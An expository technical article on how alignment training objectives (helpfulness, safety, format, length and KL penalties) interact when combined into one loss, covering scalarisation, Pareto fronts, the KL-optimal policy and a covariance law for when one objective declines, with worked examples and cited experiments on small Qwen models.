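# How alignment training objectives behave when combined in one loss

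## What it means for training objectives to compose

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant that answers questions, declines dangerous requests and keeps to a usable format. Developers usually pursue these goals together by adding an objective for each into one quantity that the training algorithm raises or lowers.

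An objective is one thing that developers want training to improve, expressed as a reward to raise or a loss to lower. Objectives compose if they keep their intended effects when trained together. Adding them together does not guarantee this, because the algorithm optimizes the total, and one objective can get worse as long as the others improve by more.

### From a loss to a trained policy

A loss maps the model's parameters θ, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to a single number that is lower when the model does better. Its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises with each parameter. Training repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. When the loss is a sum w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, its gradient is w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂, so each step is a single update that combines the contributions of both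 objectives. Combining several objectives into one number, by a weighted sum or some other rule, is called scalarisation.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt x. This makes the model a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

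The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of good responses by lowering −log π(y | x) on them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token of a given response gets the same upward push. SFT therefore cannot mark a response as bad.

Judgements of better and worse usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one (y_c, "chosen") to the other (y_r, "rejected"). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard loss as −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trained model then scores new responses in place of a person. For mathematics or code, a program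 that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training weights each response by its advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains another network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't need that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

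Enough training against an imperfect reward produces responses that score well but read badly. Lambert mentions repeated text and sudden switches of language. The usual protection is a KL penalty, with training maximising the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference model π_ref is typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes a term of β log 2, or about 0.69β, to the averaged penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Many recent reasoning models are trained without the penalty, partly because checkable rewards are harder to exploit.

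Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same KL-penalised objective and skips both the reward model and the sampling. Its loss on a preference pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

The loss depends only on how much more the chosen response gains in probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does, and it falls as this gap grows.

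### Where a term can enter

A combined loss for an assistant might look like this:

L(θ) = −E[ w₁ r_help(x, y) + w₂ r_safe(x, y) + w₃ r_format(x, y) ] + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first expectation is over the policy's own responses. The last is over ordinary documents z, and lowering that term keeps the model good at predicting normal text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, was trained with a similar loss that had one learned reward instead of three. Its developers added the document term because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's performance on standard language benchmarks.

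Most new goals are added through the reward. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a model trained by GRPO on rewards for factual accuracy, safety, format and helpfulness. For agents that use software tools, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) adds an alignment score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, then subtracts a length penalty of (L − 400)/400 for any turn of L tokens beyond 400. The formula has no explicit weights, so the range of each term determines its relative influence. The penalty is one point for a turn of 800 tokens and three points for a turn of 1,600, which equals the full range of the alignment score.

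Rewards can also be combined by multiplication. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses R = P_h P_f (R_s + R_c − P_r). It adds a score for safety (R_s) to a score for not refusing needlessly (R_c), subtracts a penalty for faulty retrieval (P_r), and multiplies the result by checks for hallucination (P_h) and format (P_f). A response that fails the hallucination check receives zero however safe it is, which no finite weight in a sum would guarantee.

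Other terms go directly into the loss and have their own gradient. Examples are the document term above and the imitation term on the chosen response, which some developers add to DPO because DPO alone controls only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The KL penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. Wang and colleagues show that in the plain policy gradient the penalty amounts to replacing the reward r by r − β log(π/π_ref), so the two placements are equivalent. In GRPO they differ. A penalty in the reward goes through the subtraction and division that produce advantages, but the standard version of GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where neither step is applied to it. The same β can therefore restrain the policy by different amounts depending on where the penalty is placed.

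The KL penalty is also the standard example of a regulariser, a term that restrains or stabilises training and states no goal of its own. This distinction reflects the developer's purpose and doesn't change the arithmetic. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (Peitz and Hotegni, 2024) uses the old practice of adding λ‖θ‖² to a loss to keep parameters small as an example. Up to a constant factor, the result is a weighted sum of two objectives, with weight 1/(1+λ) on the task loss and λ/(1+λ) on the penalty. At λ = 1, the two have equal weight. A regulariser can therefore compete with the stated goals just as those goals can compete with one another.

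The least visible way to weight objectives is through the data mix. Suppose three quarters of the training examples are reasoning problems and one quarter are general queries, roughly the mix Lambert gives for one SFT stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If each example counts equally, the average step is 0.75 times the gradient for reasoning plus 0.25 times the gradient for general queries. These coefficients act as weights even though they aren't written into the loss.

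### Three senses of composing

"These objectives work together" can mean at least three different things, and a training run can satisfy one of them and fail another.

- Sense (a): the joint optimum serves each objective as well as training on that objective alone would.
- Sense (b): adding a term leaves no other objective worse than it was before training.
- Sense (c): changing a weight shifts the balance between the objectives predictably.

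The three senses use different baselines. Testing for sense (a) means comparing the result with a separate run on a single objective, which takes extra compute and which developers often skip. Testing for sense (b) requires only a measurement of the starting model. Sense (c) concerns a family of runs at different weights, and developers rely on it when they raise the safety weight in the hope of a somewhat safer model.

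The two baselines can give opposite results. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on competition mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Final accuracy was 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward and 0.359 when the reward was a weighted sum of all three. Accuracy therefore fell well short in sense (a) but not in sense (b), because it still finished 0.34 above its starting value. A developer who compared the model only with its starting point would have missed this shortfall.

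One case in the same study narrowly fails sense (b). On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, a related model gained 0.19 on satisfying the constraints but ended 0.04 below its starting value on helpfulness. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.03.

### Two small examples

The smallest case with no conflict has two parameters, a and b, and the losses (a − 1)² and (b − 1)², which each depend on a different parameter. For any positive weights, the weighted sum is lowest at a = 1 and b = 1, where both losses are zero. Training on either loss alone could not make it any lower, so sense (a) holds exactly. Sense (b) also holds, because a loss that ends at zero cannot be higher than when it started.

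That describes the optimum, and a real run stops somewhere short of it. If a run starts from a = b = 0, where each loss is 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each step shrinks the distance of a from its target by 18% and the distance of b by 2%. After 50 steps, the loss on a is practically zero while the loss on b is still about 0.13. After 500 steps, both are negligible. The weights don't change where the run converges, but they strongly affect how close a and b are to their targets at step 50.

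Two losses that share a parameter can conflict. For example, (a − 1)² is lowest at a = 1, while (a + 1)² is lowest at a = −1. Minimizing their equally weighted sum gives a = 0, where each loss is 1, although either would reach zero if trained alone. The two gradients at a = 0 are −2 and +2. They cancel, which is the extreme case of gradient conflict, so further training doesn't change a.

Sense (a) fails here under every choice of weights. Sense (c) holds well, because a developer can calculate the result in advance. With weights w₁ and w₂, the optimum is a = (w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂), so a three-to-one ratio gives a = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 2.25. Whether sense (b) holds depends on the starting point. Starting from a = 3, where the losses are 4 and 16, training with equal weights reduces both to 1. Starting from a = 1, where the first objective is already perfectly met, the same training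 raises its loss from 0 to 1. Post-training usually starts from a capable model, and the objectives that model already meets well can worsen the most.

### Trade-off and interference

In the shared example, no algorithm could bring both losses to zero. Multi-objective optimisation provides the standard way to describe such a limit. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective values that Pareto optimal outcomes achieve. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats the alignment of language models as a multi-objective problem, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives.

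For the shared parameter, the front consists of the losses at every a from −1 to 1. Moving within that range lowers one loss and raises the other, so the trade-off is unavoidable. Which point is best depends on what the model is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that a customer-service application might favour harmlessness and a teaching tool might favour reasoning and factual accuracy. A run that ended at a = 3 would be off the front, because moving to a = 1 lowers both losses. With separate parameters, the front is a single point where both losses are zero, so there is no trade-off. The loss of 0.13 left on b after 50 steps is avoidable interference. It came from the weights and the early stop, and training the same objectives differently would have removed it without raising the loss on a.

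A weighted sum can also land on the front and still give a poor compromise, because it cannot reach every part of the front. Suppose training could produce only three models, with losses (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, the balanced model always totals 0.6, while the better of the two extreme models totals at most 0.5, so the weighted sum never selects the balanced one. Sense (c) fails too, because moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the result from one extreme to the other, and most other changes in w have no effect. Chen and colleagues and, more recently, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) state the general result that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a front. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum, would pick the balanced model at equal weights.

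Nobody can draw the Pareto front for a real language model, so distinguishing a necessary trade-off from avoidable damage depends on comparing training methods. Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for any training on a combined score that improves some objectives while others get worse. The term covers both movement along the front and avoidable damage, and their results seem to include both. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten scalarisation methods they compared improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, while accuracy under the plain weighted sum fell from its peak. The model and the objectives were the same, so the loss was avoidable. The results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base are less clear. The two methods with the best final accuracy, 0.44, produced responses three to four times as long as those of the next best method, which reached 0.42. That looks at least partly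 like a real exchange of brevity for accuracy. The success on Qwen3 doesn't show that Qwen2.5 could have matched it, because a front is specific to a model and a set of objectives.

Length penalties raise the same difficulty. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt, from 22.8 to 24.6, and its reasoning grew much longer. A second run added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cut the reward to zero by 16,000. That run scored 20.91, about 3.7 points below the run without the penalty. This was also below the model's score before any reinforcement learning, so the added term failed sense (b). The paper attributes the drop to tasks that need many steps of reasoning, which would make it a trade-off. But the median length of reasoning fell to 4,012 tokens, about half the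 length at which the penalty starts. Some of that shortening probably came from reducing the number of very long responses. The rest earned no reward under the penalty as written, and if it also lowered accuracy, that part of the drop was interference.

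## What a weighted sum of rewards asks for

A training run can fall short of its objective, as the two-parameter example did when it stopped after 50 steps. To see what the objective itself implies, we assume for now that training always finds the best possible policy. For a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty, that policy has an exact formula, which we can use to calculate whether two rewards compose.

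### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and write R(y) = Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) for the weighted total that response y scores. Suppose also that the policy is unrestricted, so that it can assign any probabilities to the responses as long as they add up to 1. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ],

which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Now define the policy

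π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of R(y) makes the reference model cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy π scores exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) lower. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) uses this identity to compare ways of sampling from π*.

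The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the response's total score. If one response scores a point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Only the ratios wᵢ/β matter, so doubling every weight and β together leaves the optimum unchanged. The individual scores matter only through their total. With equal weights, responses scoring (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. A response that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero whatever the weights are.

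### A product of single-reward policies

Training on reward rᵢ alone, with the same reference model and the same β, has the optimum πᵢ ∝ π_ref exp(rᵢ/β), where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Raising each of these policies to the power wᵢ and multiplying them together gives

Π πᵢ^wᵢ ∝ π_ref^(Σwᵢ) exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β).

If the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side is π* again. Training on the weighted sum therefore has the same optimum as training one specialist per reward and taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, along with versions for other penalties. Those versions combine the specialists through a function other than the logarithm, so the geometric average is specific to the KL penalty.

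A response has a high geometric average only if every specialist with a substantial weight gives it a reasonable probability. An ordinary average is less strict. If one specialist gives a response probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is about 0.25, but the geometric average is about 0.007.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the weights don't sum to 1, the product also includes the reference model, raised to the power 1 − Σwᵢ. For two rewards with unit weights, the optimum is proportional to π₁π₂/π_ref. Each specialist already contains one copy of the reference model, so dividing by π_ref removes the extra copy.

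The identity depends on three conditions that are easy to break in practice. The specialists must share a reference model, or the product will contain a blend of their reference models. They must also share β. If π₁ comes from training at β = 0.5 and π₂ from training at β = 1, their equal-weight product is proportional to π_ref exp(r₁ + r₂/2), which is the optimum for a two-to-one weighting. Finally, each specialist must be an exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

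The last condition is that the product must be over whole responses, because multiplying the next-token probabilities at each step gives a different distribution. Kurennoy and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that both begin with token A with probability 3/8 and token B with probability 5/8. After A, both policies give two endings equal probability. After B, one policy gives probability 0.9 to the first ending and the other gives 0.9 to the second. The equal-weight product over whole responses makes all four responses equally likely, so a response begins with B with probability 1/2. Under the token-by-token product that probability stays at 5/8, because the two policies have the same first-token probabilities and differ only in what follows B.

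The gap can be large over a long response. Kurennoy and colleagues trained one version of the small open model Gemma-4-E2B-it for accuracy and another for brevity, then combined them on school mathematics problems. At equal weights, the token-by-token distribution had an average KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from the whole-response product. Sampling several responses and selecting among them to correct for the gap raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the weights, and shortened responses by 16 to 42 tokens. The gap matters most for methods that train separate policies and mix them, but it also means that multiplying next-token probabilities only roughly predicts the result of joint training.

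### Adding a reward at a fixed β

Developers often add a new reward without changing β. Write W for the sum of the weights and r̄ for the weighted average of the rewards, so that R = W r̄. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref exp(r̄/(β/W)), so training on the sum at β is the same as training on the average at β/W. For example, three rewards with unit weights at β = 0.3 are equivalent to their average at β = 0.1. Relative to the rewards, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is a third as strong as it would be with a single reward on the same scale.

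Liu and colleagues used the same equivalence, between multiplying a reward by λ and dividing β by λ, to estimate the effect of a weaker penalty without retraining. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a question about making a fake credit card. At λ = 1, the model as trained, the response was a clear warning. At λ = 10 it was still a warning, but the text was starting to lose coherence. In another experiment, they rewarded a small summarisation model for length, and a weaker penalty produced more length reward and worse summaries. Neither experiment added a second reward, but in the formula a larger total weight has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

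One way to avoid this is to make the weights sum to 1 and keep the penalty outside the weighted sum, as *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) does. The penalty then keeps its strength relative to the average reward, but each reward has less influence. A reward with weight ½, for example, has the influence it would have alone at twice the β. Adding a reward therefore weakens either the penalty or the other rewards, depending on the convention. How much that matters depends on how the rewards overlap. Two near-copies of the same helpfulness reward, each with unit weight, act like one such reward at half the β, which is probably not what the developer intended. Two unrelated rewards can each have their full effect, as the next example shows.

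### When a second reward costs nothing

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, with scores of (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on two rewards. Let β and both weights equal 1. The optimum multiplies the four probabilities by e², e, e and 1, then rescales them to sum to 1.

| Scores | Reference model | First reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
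| (1, 1) | 0.250 | 0.366 | 0.534 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.366 | 0.197 |
| (0, 1) | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.197 |
| (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.072 |
| Chance of satisfying the first reward | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The chance of satisfying the first reward is (e² + e)/(e² + 2e + 1) = e/(e + 1), or 0.731. Training on the first reward alone gives the same chance, so the rewards compose in sense (a). The second reward moves probability from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the chance of satisfying the first. The policy ends up further from the reference model, though, with a KL divergence of 0.222 nats instead of 0.111. With weights of ½ each, the chance of satisfying the first reward would fall to 0.622, purely because of the dilution described above.

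If we now remove the (1, 1) response and make the other three equally likely before training, training on the first reward alone gives the (1, 0) response a probability of e/(e + 2), or 0.576. Adding the second reward lowers this to e/(2e + 1), or 0.422. The rewards, the weights and β are the same as before, but sense (a) now fails because adding the second reward moves probability from the (1, 0) response to the (0, 1) response.

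Sense (b) still holds if training starts from the reference model, whose chance of satisfying the first reward was 0.333. It fails if a developer trains on the first reward and then adds the second, using the model from the first stage as the new reference. The exponentials multiply, so the final policy is the same as before, but the chance of satisfying the first reward falls from 0.576 to 0.422 during the second stage.

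How well the two rewards combine therefore depends on how often the reference model already produces responses that satisfy both. If (1, 1) has a probability of 1% and the other three outcomes share the rest equally, adding the second reward lowers the chance of satisfying the first from 0.583 to 0.442, which is nearly as bad as if the model never produced (1, 1). If (1, 1) has a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, adding the second reward raises the chance of satisfying the first slightly, from 0.803 to 0.825.

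A smaller β, or larger weights, can raise the probability of a rare response that satisfies both rewards, but not if that response starts with zero probability. At β = 0.1, the 1% response receives almost all of the probability, and the chance of satisfying each reward is above 0.99. Without that response, the chance stays at about 0.5 however small β becomes. Real training can fall short of the formula here, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and a one-in-a-million response may never appear. Fine-tuning the policy on examples that satisfy both rewards, before starting reinforcement learning, would address the problem more directly than adjusting the weights.

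The same pair of rewards can be compatible on one prompt and conflict on another. A helpful answer to a cooking question is usually also safe. When a prompt asks how to build a weapon, there may be no response that fully satisfies both a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. An average over prompts mixes the two cases.

### Which trade-offs linear weights can reach

In the last example, each of the conflicting responses satisfied one reward. Suppose there is also a compromise, so the three possible responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and there is no KL penalty. As with the three models in the previous section, no weights select the balanced response, because if the weights sum to 1, it totals 0.4 and one of the other two totals at least 0.5. A KL penalty keeps some probability on the balanced response, but if the reference model produces the three responses equally often, no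 choice of non-negative weights and β raises that probability above its initial one third.

But unlike a choice between fixed models, a policy can randomise. Choosing the (1, 0) response half the time and the (0, 1) response the other half gives expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced response's (0.4, 0.4) on both. The balanced response is therefore not on the Pareto front of expected rewards, and maximising the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

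The argument works for any two policies. Following policy A with probability t and policy B otherwise is also a policy, and its expected rewards lie on the straight line between those of A and B. The set of achievable expected rewards is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for decisions made over many steps. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adds that, with finitely many states and actions, the set has flat faces and corners. In this example, the set is the triangle whose corners are the rewards of the three responses.

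At every point on the front of such a set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* concludes that if policies can randomise, every Pareto optimal policy can be found with some choice of linear weights. This isn't guaranteed for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt. Among those, the balanced response is Pareto optimal, but it isn't optimal for any choice of weights.

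Randomising does not help a user who wants every answer balanced, because each answer from the coin toss completely fails one of the two rewards. Suppose the user judges an answer by the lower of its two scores. The coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), and the lower of these is 0.5. But every individual answer scores 0 on one reward, so the user's average satisfaction is 0, compared with 0.4 for the balanced response. *gTLO* (2022) uses the term "scalarised expected return" for averaging the scores before applying the user's judgement, and "expected scalarised return" for applying the judgement to each outcome before averaging. For a weighted sum the two are equal, so no choice of weights can express a preference for balance within each answer.

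Peng, Tian and Fain study how to maximise the expected scalarised return in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. This is awkward when rewards arrive over many steps, because the value of the next reward depends on the rewards already accumulated, so their method has to keep track of them. A language model that receives its scores once, for the complete response, avoids this difficulty. The developer can use the lower of each response's two scores as the reward. The formula for π* then applies with R(y) = min(r₁(y), r₂(y)), and the balanced response becomes the most likely of the three. Multiplying the two scores would have a similar effect.

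Even when linear weights can reach a trade-off, they may not be able to single it out. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two has the same total at equal weights, while any other weights make one action alone optimal. No linear weights can therefore single out a 70–30 mixture, although Tchebycheff scalarisation can single out each point.

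A KL penalty removes these ties by giving every setting of the weights exactly one optimum. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that sweeping the weights passes through the whole front if each objective includes the penalty and the policy is unrestricted. The sweep can be very uneven. For example, suppose there are only two responses, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally likely under the reference model. At β = 1, moving w from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the first from 0.27 to 0.73. At β = 0.05, moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 raises it from 0.12 to 0.88, and it changes much less over the rest of the range. In general, the trade-off moves fastest where the difference between the two rewards varies most across the policy's responses, and a smaller β speeds it up. So sense (c) holds for the direction of change, since raising an objective's weight never lowers that objective,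 but equal changes in weight can have very unequal effects.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts with one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring trade-offs was 5.9 times the smallest. Choosing the weights to even out the spacing reduced this ratio to 2.9, although that figure varied a lot between evaluation batches. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

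A small β also makes the choice of weights harder to undo. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest weighted score, which leaves anyone whose weights favour a different response worse off. If training uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model ends up giving the (1, 0) response. A user with the opposite weights would value that response at 0.4 and the (0, 1) response at 0.6.

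### What a limited network can represent

The convexity argument holds only if every mixture of two policies is available, and a network of limited size may be able to represent both policies but not their mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines this limit in small linear networks that share one layer across several prediction tasks. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task reaches its own optimum under any positive weights. In the narrower networks the paper analyses, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and balanced trade-offs can lie in the valleys where the surfaces meet, at points that no weighted sum selects.

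Hu and colleagues checked this on a robot-arm dataset with three tasks and a shared layer of width one. Across 100,000 random choices of weights, the solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and missed much of the region that balances all three. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients differently did find balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues also show that choosing at random between two networks restores convexity. A large language model samples its tokens at random and may be able to imitate such a choice within a single network, so it isn't clear how much of this limit applies to language models.

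Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that it does carry over, because a language model's objectives are a highly non-convex function of its parameters. The objectives are non-convex, but that isn't enough to show that it carries over. The problem that Jiang and colleagues study is also non-convex in the policy, and it becomes convex when they rewrite it in terms of how often each action occurs. The answer depends on which distributions the network can represent.

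The experiments don't settle it either. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their methods multiplies the total reward by a factor that grows when training finds a new trade-off. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, this method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut average length from 701 to 619 tokens, with slightly better clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly, but responses became shorter and clearer. A common factor leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest weighted total. Any gain must come from how training proceeds, or from a change in the relative strength of a KL penalty. Their other method does shift weight between objectives during training, and it found better trade-offs than three fixed settings. That result would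 be explained by a non-convex front or by fixed-weight runs that hadn't reached their optimum. The second explanation is plausible because some objectives levelled off much earlier than others.

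## When a rising total score makes one objective worse

Training approaches the optimal policy through many small updates. Each update is meant to raise the total score, but it can lower an individual objective. Lu and Jiang derive a condition for this, which they call the covariance law. To first order, an update improves an objective only if responses that do well on that objective also tend to have a high total score.

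### One small update

Take a single prompt, and let p be the current policy and s(y) the total score of response y. Lu and Jiang model an update as the choice of a new policy q that maximises

E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p).

This is the problem from the previous section, with the current policy as the reference model and 1/η in place of β, so a small η means a small step. The solution is p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y))/Z. When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the policy's average total score. Dividing one by the other gives

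p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

A response gains probability if its total score is above average and loses probability if it is below. To find the effect on one objective, multiply both sides by its reward r(y) and add up over all responses:

change in the average of r ≈ η Σ_y p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r, s).

The covariance is the average of (r − r̄)(s − s̄) over the policy's own responses. The objective improves if the covariance is positive and gets worse if it is negative. With many prompts, the change is η times the average of the per-prompt covariances.

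The total score s can't fall under this idealised update, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. For a weighted sum, that variance equals the sum of wᵢ Cov(rᵢ, s). So whenever the total score varies, at least one objective must improve, but the others can get worse.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that gives only two responses to a prompt. Suppose one is a full, correct solution to a maths problem and the other is a short, wrong answer. The solution scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and the wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the solution's total is 0.4 and the wrong answer's is 0.6, so each update adds 0.2η to the log-odds of the wrong answer. At η = 1, a policy that starts with a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer reaches 50% after 11 updates and 90% after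 22. Over those 22 updates, the average total score rises at every step while average accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

If p is now the probability of the wrong answer, the covariance of accuracy with the total is −0.2p(1 − p). It is −0.018 at the start, −0.05 halfway and −0.018 again after 22 updates. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that the policy almost never gives the wrong answer or that it almost always does.

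### How a large weight reverses an objective

For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance that decides the fate of the first objective is

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ Var(r₁) + w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂).

The first term is never negative, so if the two rewards have zero or positive covariance, no positive weights can make the first objective fall. The covariance was zero in the previous section's example with four equally likely responses, so adding the second reward didn't lower the first objective. If the covariance is negative, a large enough w₂ makes the second term outweigh the first, and the first objective falls.

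Without the (1, 1) response, the remaining three score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If they are equally likely, each reward averages 1/3 and has a variance of 1/3 − 1/9, or 0.222. No response earns both rewards, so their covariance is 0 − 1/9, or −0.111. The first objective therefore falls when the second objective's weight is more than twice the first's.

That threshold applies only to the first update, because the covariances change with the policy. The table shows how the average of the first reward changes over repeated updates at η = 0.1, with the first weight fixed at 1.

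| Second weight | Start | 5 updates | 20 updates | 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.468 | 0.498 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.346 | 0.259 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.231 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

With a second weight of 1.5, the first objective improves for about five updates and then declines. The (1, 0) response has a total score of 1, so it gains probability as long as the average total is below 1. As the (0, 1) response becomes more common, the average rises above 1 and the (1, 0) response starts to lose probability. Any second weight above 1 eventually has this effect unless something limits how far the policy moves, such as a KL penalty against a fixed reference model. At β = 0.5, for example, the optimal policy is the one in the 20-update column.

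A rising total can also make one objective worse when the rewards are positively correlated, because some methods transform the rewards before adding them. The method in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the correlation between rewards so that their shared variation doesn't count twice. This can leave one of the original rewards with a negative effective weight. In a maths experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the method lowered the one with the smaller weight.

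PPO and GRPO also differ from the idealised update by clipping, which means ignoring a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. Lu and Jiang show that the guarantee of improvement still holds if clipping removes a small enough part of the update.

### Training runs in which accuracy fell

Lu and Jiang's main experiments use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity described earlier. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and compared their own method with nine other ways of combining the rewards. These include the plain weighted sum, a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation, a method that treats conciseness and clarity as constraints, and four methods that combine the objectives' gradients.

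A run counted as interference if one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than the noise level and by more than 15% of its range. By this test, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of these runs used one of the Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the weighted-sum run on Qwen3 mentioned earlier. The instruction-tuned model did worst relative to its starting point. Under nine of the ten methods, its accuracy ended between 0.38 and 0.46, below its starting value of 0.48, so it failed in sense (b). The base model passed in that sense largely because its accuracy started at 0.02.

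Reinforcement learning is unstable even with one reward. In the runs on the Qwen2.5 base model described earlier, accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when trained alone and 0.141 under the weighted sum, so most of the drop came from training the objectives together. Responses were 505 tokens long when training on accuracy alone and 113 under the weighted sum. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token responses and no correct answers.

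The conciseness reward probably explains part of this. It compares each response with the running average length of responses in training, so as responses get shorter, a response must be shorter still to earn the same reward. It therefore keeps rewarding cuts at lengths where a reward with a fixed target would have stopped.

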